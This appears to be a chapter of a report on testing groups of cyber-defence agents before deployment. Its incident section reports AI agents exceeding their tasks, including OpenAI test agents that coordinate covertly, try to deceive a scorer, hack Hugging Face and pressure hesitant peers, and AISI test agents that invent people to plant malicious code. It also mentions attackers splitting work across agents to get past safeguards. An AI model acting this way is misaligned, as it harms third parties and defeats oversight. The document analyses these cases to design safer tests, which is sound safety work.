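(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9(1 − s) + s) / (0.01(1 − s) + s).

| Suspicion of the restoring agent (s) | Estimated chance that the server is compromised |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 32% |

If the isolating agent cuts off the server whenever the chance is above 50%, it does so in the first two cases but not in the third. High suspicion protects the company from a false report but lets an intruder stay if the report is true.

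Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so agents can improve at one task without getting worse at the other. But they have to judge each report better, since being more suspicious of every report would not be enough. Anthropic compares this with courts, which discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. The wholesaler could have a second agent inspect the altered file, so that two agents could confirm what only one knew before. This works only if an intruder who controls the first agent can't also control the second or change what it sees.

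These results apply only to agents that exchange reports and weigh them against each other. The wholesaler's own agents do little of this, but a national warning service would depend on it. In the earlier example, 40 companies block a parcel carrier because of one mistaken observation. A company that knows the carrier is legitimate would be like the lone member with the decisive fact, and would face what looks like 40 independent confirmations.

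The lying scout illustrates how false evidence can provoke a defence, but it was an easier opponent than a real attacker. It lied at a fixed rate and did not adjust to the listener, so the listener could learn from repeated contradictions. An intruder who controlled one of the wholesaler's agents could let it report honestly for months and then make it lie once. The agent's record of accuracy would not help anyone predict that lie, though a second inspection might still expose it.

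### Groups built on different models

Every group in Anthropic's conflict experiment had three copies of one model, but the wholesaler's agents could run on models from several companies. A mixed group might be less likely to agree on a truce, much as the models in Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment chose conflicting directions when pulling over. Copies of Mythos 5 may settle so often partly because the same proposal is acceptable to each of them.

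Researchers could test this by repeating the conflict experiment with three different models and comparing the outcomes with those for three copies of each. As *The Agents Called a Truce* notes, Anthropic published its findings as a blog post with no formal paper, appendix or code, so anyone repeating the experiment will have to reconstruct the instructions and the server. If the results differ, it may be hard to tell whether the mixture of models or the reconstruction caused the difference.

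## Incidents involving automated defenders and groups of agents

The laboratory conflicts between agents were set up deliberately. Unplanned incidents are better evidence that a problem can arise by itself, although they are usually less well recorded. None of the incidents below involved defence agents from several suppliers on one network, so each is relevant to only part of the wholesaler's problem.

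### A worm that removed another worm

In August 2003 a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) called Blaster spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It infected at least 100,000 machines (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005, *The Blaster Worm*). Blaster appeared on 11 August and a second worm, Welchia (or Nachi), on 18 August, according to a chronology from the network operators' group NANOG. Welchia's author seems to have meant it as a cure for Blaster. According to Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, it entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine.

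Like a playbook, Welchia followed fixed steps without human approval. Each copy first searched for machines by sending pings, short messages that check whether a machine is present at an address. Each machine that Welchia infected then sent pings too. According to BGPexpert, these pings flooded some networks but added little traffic to others.

Welchia's pings were 92 bytes long. If each copy sent 100 a second (an invented rate), one copy would use 0.07 megabits a second and 1,000 copies would use 74, about three-quarters of a 100-megabit link. The flood was emergent because a test on one machine would have shown a successful repair and little traffic. Welchia's author could still have foreseen it by multiplying the traffic from one copy by the number of copies.

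Pearson's *Urgent* (2003), an alert to universities on 19 August, passed on reports of serious network slowdowns. At Oakland University, Welchia's pings effectively stopped all traffic, although Rowe (2003), who worked there, said a power cut had added to the trouble. Symantec raised its threat rating for Welchia from two to four and said the worm was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, according to ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003).

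The response to Welchia also did damage. Some universities blocked all ICMP traffic, the control messages that include pings. Just over an hour after his alert, Pearson passed on reports that this broke Microsoft's directory service, which manages logins on Windows networks. He suggested blocking only 92-byte pings, which would stop the worm without affecting the directory service. People chose the broader block in this case, but an isolating agent with a similar rule could make the same mistake faster, and on every network that used the agent.

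Traffic returned to normal only when the Nachi/Welchia worm began removing itself at the start of 2004. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that owners had cleaned only 20% to 30% of infected machines before then.

These accounts come from individual operators and a security firm, and they don't measure the total harm. Some of the slowdowns may have had other causes, because Blaster was still active and an email virus, Sobig.F, appeared within a day of Welchia. Welchia also spread without permission, so it is weak evidence of how often a product that owners choose and can switch off would cause a flood.

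### One update on millions of machines

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, a product that watches machines for attacks and can block them. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the update made Falcon check 21 pieces of information when its code supplied only 20. Falcon looked for the missing one in memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so people had to repair them by hand.

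Each machine would have crashed on its own, so this was a correlated failure rather than a chain reaction like the wholesaler's isolations. CrowdStrike's earlier tests had allowed the 21st item to match anything, so Falcon had never needed to read it. Running the finished update on one ordinary machine would have exposed the fault, and sending it to a few customers first would have limited the harm. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases afterwards.

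The outage shows how a shared product can disable a backup. If the wholesaler's restoring agent had run on a Windows machine protected by Falcon, it could have crashed along with the machines it was supposed to rebuild. The outage doesn't show how defence agents respond to each other, because Falcon made no decision that depended on another agent.

### The flash crash

Programs that respond to each other can cause harm within minutes, as they did in US markets on 6 May 2010. According to a report that September by the SEC and the CFTC, the two US market regulators, a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the trading volume and so made the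 selling program sell faster. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The fall in price had meanwhile spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60% above or below those of moments before. Testing the selling program on recorded trades would not have revealed this feedback, because recorded trades do not change in response to new sales. However, this was one day in an already nervous market, and trading programs have different aims from defence agents.

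### How OpenAI's agents found each other

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were supposed to work alone, without internet access, on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and collect a secret string, or flag, as proof. OpenAI had run the tests without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure what the models could do.

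The research organisation METR, with help from Redwood Research, examined how the agents worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

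All the agents could install software from the same internal store, where users could see one another's activity. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents there and left a request for help where they would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started.

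### What passed between the agents

METR sorted most of the messages and files from 7 to 13 July by content.

| What the agents posted | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Messages to coordinate work | 3,810 |
| Automatic status reports | 3,115 |

The agent that founded the message board handed its notes to another agent that had the same task and more time left. The second agent then became a leading coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

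The agents also invented rules for sharing tools. An agent could claim ownership of a tool, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposed step. These rules sometimes worked, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before taking a risky step. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

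Within hours the group had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They got this idea from the paper that introduced ExploitGym. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. They could not easily test their belief, because each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer.

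Hundreds of agents thus spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. Their failures were correlated, and adding more agents with the same model and the same paper did not correct them.

This work led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them for the others. The next day the same agent found a way to extract protected data, a second agent confirmed it, and hundreds switched to the attack. About 700 agents took part altogether, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand.

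Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but such hesitation rarely changed what they did. METR found one agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another that kept its illegitimate access but refused to delete or restart machines.

### The harm and the missed warnings

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own tests until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

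There had been earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI's report gives the sequence:

- In mid-May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in the software store, and later that month an internal team saw some of this activity.
- On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to an ExploitGym test and an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test need not stop.
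- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought the store down. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents created a new message board.

OpenAI had trained the research model while an earlier message board existed. Replacing the store removed the messages, but the model kept what it had learned. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an approved tool, and believes that this training led to their habit of improvising other channels. In one training run, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about level while the more serious kind had risen sharply. A supplier that counted only how often its agents communicated would have missed that rise.

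In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its public products could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. That may not be enough for a large group, because one agent was enough to start the incident. If the same reduction applied to the 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 12 would remain.

The evidence has unusual weaknesses. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigation to 7–13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything it read dated from 7 July or later. METR could not question the research model, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of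 them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account. When an investigator checks agents with a copy of the same model, the copy may share their errors, just as the wholesaler's isolating and restoring agents might share each other's.

These were attacking agents with reduced safeguards, so we can't infer from their behaviour how often defence agents would form such a group. But defence agents could find each other in the same way. The wholesaler's agents, for example, might also install software from a single store. A company that relies on its agents being separate would need to check every service they share.

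### Whether the group made its members worse

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites the intrusion as evidence that groups of agents are often unsafe even when each agent is safe on its own. Some agents justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were already doing it. They also used methods that others had shared, so the group could do more than its members could alone.

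He cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The group may therefore have attracted agents that were already misbehaving and given them an excuse to continue. That could also explain why he had seen no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the attack.

Anderson relied mainly on a talk that OpenAI gave on 5 August, before METR published its findings. Those findings give some support to both readings. METR used a language model to label the reasons why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. For 97 agents, the reasons included getting information about the scorer or access to it, which would help with their own tasks. Only 21 agents had helping the others as a reason, and 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. METR did not check these labels in detail, but they suggest that most agents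 joined at least partly to help with their own tasks.

Some agents, however, helped the group by volunteering for experiments that could end their own runs, and others pressured those that hesitated. One volunteer agreed to stop early even though it had a very large budget left. But many of the volunteers, including that one, already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they thought they had little to lose.

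The agents probably arrived intending to cheat, and the group then probably supplied the methods, the scale and this particular target. To separate these effects, researchers could show a copy of the message board to agents that have solvable tasks and have not begun to cheat, and count how many change their behaviour.

Anderson's clearer example is a real case of the split tasks that Makins and colleagues studied. The hacking group GTG-1002, whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, got past Anthropic's safeguards by having one Claude agent divide up the work and others carry it out. But people designed this division of work, so it was not emergent.

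### Agents that used what others had left

Agents can also affect each other without running at the same time. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had internet access, and AISI had turned off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

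In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and other material it had left behind. Later agents found and used these.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledges that it chose to allow internet access and did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. Faulty instructions also led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge within the rules. This only partly explains the behaviour,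 because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

The reuse also makes the results harder to interpret. Since GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, Mythos 5 must have misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. But the runs were not independent, because later agents could build on what earlier ones had done. AISI says most of the actions stemmed from one agent's sustained activity. A single fresh start could easily have made the figure much lower or higher.

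Something similar happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the software store. The wholesaler could have the same problem if its friendly red agent created an account during a test and did not delete it. The next red agent might use that account and report a weakness that the previous agent had created, or an intruder might find the account first.

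### Why incidents give no rate

AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Even when investigators count the uneventful runs, the measured rate depends heavily on the test conditions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*. Anthropic's rate was about one incident per 47,000 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. Anthropic had meant to keep its models off the internet, whereas AISI gave its agents access and also counted unsuccessful attempts. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate at a company that runs defence agents with their normal safeguards.

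For Welchia and the CrowdStrike outage, there isn't even a count of comparable cases in which nothing went wrong. Public incidents are also a biased sample, because somebody has to notice the harm, find the cause and disclose it before an incident becomes public. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes for two months before the intrusion made this public. If a company's patching and isolating agents kept a database offline for an hour, the company might restart the server and never learn why it had failed.

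Suppose small loops between defence agents happen 1,000 times a year and companies publish one in 1,000 of them. Suppose also that large outages happen ten times a year and half become public. The public record would then show one loop and five outages each year, so outages would look five times as common as loops, even though loops were actually 100 times as common as outages. A company that designed its tests around famous incidents would focus on the rarer problem.

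## Building a test programme before deployment

A company can look for the faults its own agents could cause instead of relying on public incidents. Suppose the wholesaler has bought its five agents but has not yet let any act on live machines. It could test them in six stages, starting with the cheapest.

| Stage | Question | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard analysis | What does each agent read and change, and what could that set off in the others? | A dangerous combination of actions that nothing prevents |
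| 2. Simulation | Do the agents cause more trouble together than alone? | Chains of isolation that could keep growing, or agents that keep undoing each other's work |
| 3. Cross-play and attacker search | Do the good results survive other versions and a hostile opponent? | A combination or an attack that takes out a critical server |
| 4. Emulated network | Can staff still work while the agents act on real software? | Failed orders, or an action that nobody can undo |
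| 5. Shadow running | How often would the agents act on live data, and how often wrongly? | More wrong decisions than staff could put right |
| 6. Staged release | Do the measurements hold as the agents gain control of more machines? | A measurement heading for a dangerous level, or an off switch that fails |

The company has to turn each of these results into a number. The numbers below are only illustrations. Lohn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers needed official guidance on what counts as a pass. The experts they interviewed also wanted tests to cover more than performance, including whether operators can redirect or stop an agent and whether its logs allow an audit.

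### Listing what could go wrong

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous behaviour in a design. As Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook*, it assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed, which is what happens in the database cycle. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, sets out five steps:

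1. Decide which losses to prevent and where the system's boundary lies. The wholesaler might choose a day without orders and the theft of customer data.
2. Draw a diagram of what each agent controls and what information it gets back.
3. Ask how each action could be unsafe.
4. Work out why an agent might behave in that way.
5. Write requirements that prevent it.

For the third step, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways an action can be hazardous. The table applies them to two of the wholesaler's agents.

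| Hazard | Isolating a machine | Reinstalling a machine |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails to act | An intruder's laptop stays connected | An infected server goes back into use |
| The action itself does harm | The order database goes offline after a routine restart | The latest update disappears |
| The agent acts too early or too late | A server loses its connection halfway through an update | A laptop loses its evidence before anyone has copied it |
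| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The login server stays cut off after it is clean | A half-installed machine cannot start |

In the fourth step, the engineers look for causes. Thomas's *Developing STPA Scenarios* (2025) describes causes that include conflicting actions by another controller and missing communication with it. The isolating agent, for example, has no information about planned restarts, so it treats one as an intrusion. The company could require the patching agent to announce each restart over a protected channel, and the isolating agent to tolerate the gap in traffic that follows. The engineers would then have to analyse this rule too, because an intruder who knew about a restart could act during the gap.

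Testers also have to ask, for each agent, whether anything it changes could alter what each other agent observes. That makes 20 questions for five agents (5 × 4) and 90 for ten. If a supplier won't disclose enough about its agent to answer them, that is a reason to stop.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends STPA for AI systems because it covers losses that occur even when every part works properly. But STPA is a worst-case method, so it does not estimate how often losses will occur. It is also harder to apply to a learned policy than to a playbook, because testers often have to run the policy to find out when it takes an unsafe action.

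### Four measures of interaction

The number of follow-on actions per action is the spreading rate, r, from the chain of isolations. To measure it, testers force the isolation of a healthy machine, count the further isolations this directly causes, and subtract any that also occur in matching runs without the forced isolation. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error after k forced isolations is √(r/k), so distinguishing a rate of 0.9 from a rate of 1 takes about 350 forced isolations. The wholesaler would do better to isolate each of its 430 machines once, because a random sample could leave out the login server and the few other machines that cause most of the follow-on isolations.

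A reversal is an action that another agent undoes within a set time, such as a day. Testers should not count planned hand-overs, such as reconnecting a machine after cleaning it. In the loop over planted weaknesses, the deception agent reverses almost every repair to a decoy.

Service lost is the number of people who cannot work multiplied by the minutes each of them loses. Suppose the company loses 200 person-minutes on a simulated night with no attack and no agents. It loses 300 with only the patching agent, 350 with only the isolating agent and 250 with only the restoring agent. Those are increases of 100, 150 and 50, so running all three together should bring the loss to 500 if the agents don't affect each other. If the loss with all three is 4,000, the other 3,500 comes from the way they interact.

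The last measure is how often friendly agents touch decoys. When a clean machine touched a decoy on one day in 1,000, only 23% of decoy alarms were correct. To keep 90% of them correct, the rate x must satisfy

0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.999x) ≥ 0.9,

which allows about one day in 30,000 for each machine. Across 430 machines, that is one friendly touch every 70 days. A patching agent that scans the whole network every night would exceed this on its first night, unless the company could reliably filter out its contacts.

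### Simulating the agents alone and together

Five agents can form 31 different groups: 5 single agents, 10 pairs, 10 groups of three, 5 groups of four and the full set. A simulator can run all of them, for a total of 9,300 runs at 300 runs per group.

Tests of single agents provide the baseline, and tests of smaller groups help to locate a fault. If the full set keeps the order database offline and no pair does, at least three agents must be involved. Ten agents can form 1,023 groups, so the company might test only the 10 single agents, the 45 pairs and the full set. If the full set failed, testers could remove one agent at a time to find out which ones the fault depends on.

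In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly advise starting with few agents and a narrow range of actions. They also suggest introducing faults deliberately, such as an agent that stops responding, a late reply or two tools that give contradictory results. Testers then measure whether the group contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. At the wholesaler, testers could delay the list of isolated machines by ten minutes and see whether the restoring agent wipes a server that is already back in use.

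The simulator must let several agents act on the same machine, which CAGE 4 mostly prevents by dividing the network into separate zones. Testers should also disclose the details that the CAGE 4 audit recommended disclosing, especially whether they counted orders given or actions carried out.

The wholesaler might stop the release if the 95% range for the follow-on rate went above 0.5. At 0.5, the average chain has two isolations, and the rate would have to double before chains could grow without limit. In the earlier example, adding a second isolating agent doubled the rate.

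### What a set of clean runs can establish

Suppose a fault appears in a proportion p of runs. The probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, which for large n is about

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the fault could therefore still occur in 1% of runs. If each run represents one night, that is three or four failures a year. The wholesaler would need about 1,100 clean runs to be confident of fewer than one a year. It must restart the count whenever an agent changes, since the old runs tested a different group.

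Common faults take far fewer runs to detect. If a runaway chain appears in 31% of runs, the chance of missing it in ten runs is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2%.

These figures assume the runs are independent, which is rarely quite true. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 10 scenarios, each run 30 times. Runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, so they provide less information than runs of 300 different scenarios would. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent runs is 300 / (1 + 29ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

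| Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent independent runs | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

When agents share a model, runs of the same scenario become more correlated. If the isolating and restoring agents both use a model that misreads a certain kind of log entry, they may both misread it in all 30 runs of a scenario that contains it and in no runs of the scenarios that don't. The test programme would then benefit from more scenarios, but not from more repeats of the same ones.

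Buying agents built on different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance if the questions had few possible answers, but a second model is still not an independent check.

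The estimate applies only when conditions arise as they did in the tests, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 possible sequences of forged alerts would make the agents cut off the login server. Testers who try 300 sequences at random have a 74% chance of missing all 10. An attacker with a private copy of the agents could try all 10,000 and then use one that works.

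### Versions, partners and attackers

Suppose the wholesaler expands to ten agents and needs to allow for three versions of each: the current one, the next one, and the previous one in case of a rollback. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible configurations. At 300 runs each, testing them all would take almost 18 million runs.

Many faults need only two agents, so testers can aim to include every pair of versions at least once. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, which makes 405 combinations to cover. Fifteen configurations are enough:

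- Divide the ten agents into four teams of at most three.
- In the first nine configurations, give everyone in a team the same version number. A standard nine-row design, called an orthogonal array, chooses the numbers so that any two teams meet in all nine combinations.
- In the other six, give the members of each team different version numbers, using each of the six possible orders once.

Pairwise coverage can miss faults that occur only when three agents each run a particular version. Any three agents have 27 combinations of versions, and 15 configurations can include at most 15 of them, so at least 44% remain untested. The database cycle needs three agents, and the tests would miss it if it also needed one of those untested combinations. The method also does not cover factors other than versions, such as the order in which the agents start or how busy the network is.

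Testers would still need to run each configuration more than once. Each pair of versions appears in fewer than two of the 15 configurations on average, so a single run of each could easily miss a fault that occurs in 31% of runs. Ten runs of each, or 150 in total, would reduce the risk of missing it to about 2% or less.

Cross-play should also include agents that the wholesaler doesn't own. Adding a rival supplier's isolating agent, or one built to act late and ignore messages, would show whether the group depends on habits its members happen to share.

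Testers then search for the attackers that do the most harm. *Trident* describes a search of this kind in a simulator. The attacker should get credit for damage that the defence agents do to their own network. It should also be able to forge alerts, pose as the friendly red agent and use up any limits on the agents' actions. Testers should run a new search after each fix, because they will learn little from replaying only the old attacks.

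Finding nothing in a search is only weak evidence that the defences work, because a better attacker might have succeeded. If the search does find a weakness, the company is left with a program trained to break its own defences. Lohn and colleagues warn that such agents could do significant harm if stolen, so developers need to secure or delete them.

### Real software and real work

The fourth stage repeats the most important tests on an emulated network to catch faults that a simulator would miss. Simulated clerks place an order every minute during these tests. A failed order is a better warning than a failed connection test because an order succeeds only if the login server, the database and the clerk's machine are all working.

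With eight copies of the network, 300 one-hour runs take about a day and a half. Some runs need to last much longer because false beliefs can persist for days. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents share a chat and a file system. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

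They were organising an event, not defending a network. They came from more than one company, so using several suppliers did not prevent the error. The wholesaler's testers could add a nonexistent server to the shared list of machines and measure how long the agents keep acting on the false entry.

This stage should also test whether people can undo each kind of action while all the agents are running. If isolating the login server locks out the restoring agent, the release stops until there is another way to reconnect the server.

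Where the design relies on human approval, the reviewers need testing too. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known bad requests into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch at a realistic workload. If the agents send 30 requests an hour and each takes five minutes to check, that is 150 minutes of work every hour, so a single reviewer would fall behind or start approving requests without reading them.

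### Shadow running

Shadow running tests the agents against the wholesaler's real staff, software and traffic without carrying out the agents' decisions. Suppose the isolating agent would have isolated 60 machines in four weeks, and staff judge that 12 of those decisions were wrong. At four hours of lost work for each machine, the company would have lost 12 hours a week to mistakes, and it can decide whether that is acceptable. Even if staff found no mistakes in the 60 decisions, the true share of wrong decisions could still be about 5%, by the same 3/n rule.

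Only the first decision in each incident is reliable evidence. If the agent decides to isolate a laptop at 10:00 but the laptop stays connected, the agent will see the same suspicious traffic at 10:05 and may make another decision. From then on, it is responding to a situation that would not have existed if it had been in control.

For the same reason, shadow running cannot show reactions to actions that the agents don't carry out. When the isolating agent decides to cut off the file server, the server stays connected and no other machine starts searching for a replacement, so the recorded follow-on rate is zero even if the rate in live operation would be 1.2.

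The company can recover some of this information by letting one agent act at a time while the others stay in shadow mode. If the patching agent restarts the order database, the isolating agent will record its decision to isolate the server, and engineers will see the first half of the database cycle without an outage. They will not see the second half, because the server is never isolated and the restoring agent has nothing to restore. Testers could carry out the recorded decisions on the emulated network to see what would follow, but the results will be reliable only to the extent that it resembles the live network.

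### Releasing in stages

The agents then take control of a few live machines, and of more as the evidence improves. But a small release can be misleading, because isolations cannot spread to machines that the agents don't control. Suppose the follow-on rate would be 1.2 if the isolating agents controlled the whole network. If the company chooses the machines at random and follow-ons are equally likely to affect any machine, the rate at each stage is 1.2 times the share of machines under control.

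| Share of machines under control | Follow-on rate | Average isolations per chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 100% | 1.2 | Chains can run away |

Chains first become able to run away when the agents control about 83% of the machines. A company that checked only for outages could extend the agents to half the network and see no cause for concern. If it measured the rate, it would see an increase from 0.3 to 0.6 as coverage grew from a quarter of the network to half, predict 1.2 for the whole network, and stop expanding at half. Starting with laptops alone would be safer but would reveal almost nothing about this danger, because other machines rarely depend on a laptop.

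Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC's interim advice on agents suggests organisations may want to start in office hours, when more people are watching, and extend to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The wholesaler's patching agent normally works at night, so a daytime trial would miss the database cycle. The company would have to move some updates into the day for the trial.

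Operators should always be able to "pull the plug", according to the same advice. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, so they should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the language model. The wholesaler should use the switch deliberately at each step of the release. Switching off one agent leaves a group of four, which is one reason to simulate all 31 groups. Restoring an agent's previous version also changes the configuration, so the cross-play tests have to include old versions.

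Testing needs to continue after release because the network keeps changing, partly through the agents' own actions. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of similar agents, then faces dozens of them six months later. They recommend updating the test environment regularly and checking whether each agent has drifted from its earlier behaviour.

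### Limits on what the agents can do

Testing helps a company estimate how likely a failure is, while a limit on the agents' actions can bound the damage even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose a gateway that no agent can bypass allows five isolations in any ten minutes, counting all the agents together. The agents can then isolate at most 30 hosts an hour. If an engineer always responds within 40 minutes, they can isolate at most 20. With no response, they could still isolate all 430 hosts in a little over 14 hours, so the limit mainly gives engineers more time to respond.

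A limit on numbers treats the login server and a laptop alike, so the most important servers need their own rule, such as requiring a person's approval. Reid and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's authority at each important action. An agent that checks only at the start of a long task may act on permission that the company has since withdrawn.

An attacker can still use up the limit by forging five convincing alarms every ten minutes. The company could reserve two of the five slots for alarms that two independent sources confirm, and send refused requests to a person. The attacker would then have to fake both sources to use up all five.

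Reid and colleagues propose circuit breakers for agents from several organisations that share a limited resource. The breakers act in steps, first slowing the agents down and eventually pausing the whole system. They would keep the trigger conditions secret so that agents cannot exploit them. A complete pause is riskier for defence agents because an intruder may want to cause one. At the wholesaler, the last step should hand control to people who are ready to take it. Testers should also assume that the attacker knows the trigger conditions, since repeated probing could reveal them.

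Limits can hide faults during testing. With the gateway switched on, a chain that would otherwise keep growing appears as a steady 30 isolations an hour, which testers might mistake for a busy attack. They should measure the follow-on rate with the limit off, then switch it on and check that it holds.

### One owner and several owners

The Gradient Institute's report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources sorts groups of agents by who governs them. It covers only language-model agents. It lists some possible controls, but it does not test them on defence agents or make policy recommendations.

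An organisation that owns every agent can apply all the controls itself. Reid and colleagues mainly advise testing the assembled system in conditions close to real use. Their other suggestions include fixed formats for messages between agents, a separate identity for each agent, limits on the number of agents, and saved states to return to. For instance, a fixed format would help the restoring agent detect that a request to wipe a server omits the reason the server was isolated.

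*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary page for the report, goes a little too far in claiming that "you can't identify multi-agent failures by examining individual agents". A good test of the isolating agent alone could expose its part in the database cycle.

When agents belong to several organisations, no owner can inspect or copy them all. Reid and colleagues propose an agreement that requires every member to take part in joint tests and attack exercises and to report incidents. The members would also need a shared test environment and a way to monitor all their agents together. Without these, a company can build imitations of the other members' agents and test against those, but the results depend on how well it guesses the real agents' behaviour.

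The operator of a shared platform seems best placed to run joint tests, because it can make them a condition of joining. For the Cyber Shield, that would be the NCSC. Suppliers know their own agents better but cannot see their customers' whole networks. Lohn and colleagues suggest a test facility where agents could run without their developers seeing every detail of the networks inside, although they acknowledge that agents might extract some of those details.

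Even a willing operator could not repeat the tests after every update. If 40 companies each changed one agent a month, the combination would change 480 times a year, or more than once a day. The companies could agree on one update day a month, except for urgent security fixes.

Agents that meet on the open internet have no common operator. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator could halt a failure spreading through services that many organisations share. The technical components exist, such as the circuit breakers that pause stock markets, but no standards body has brought the operators together to combine them. It is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that stopped everyone's agents to contain a failure.
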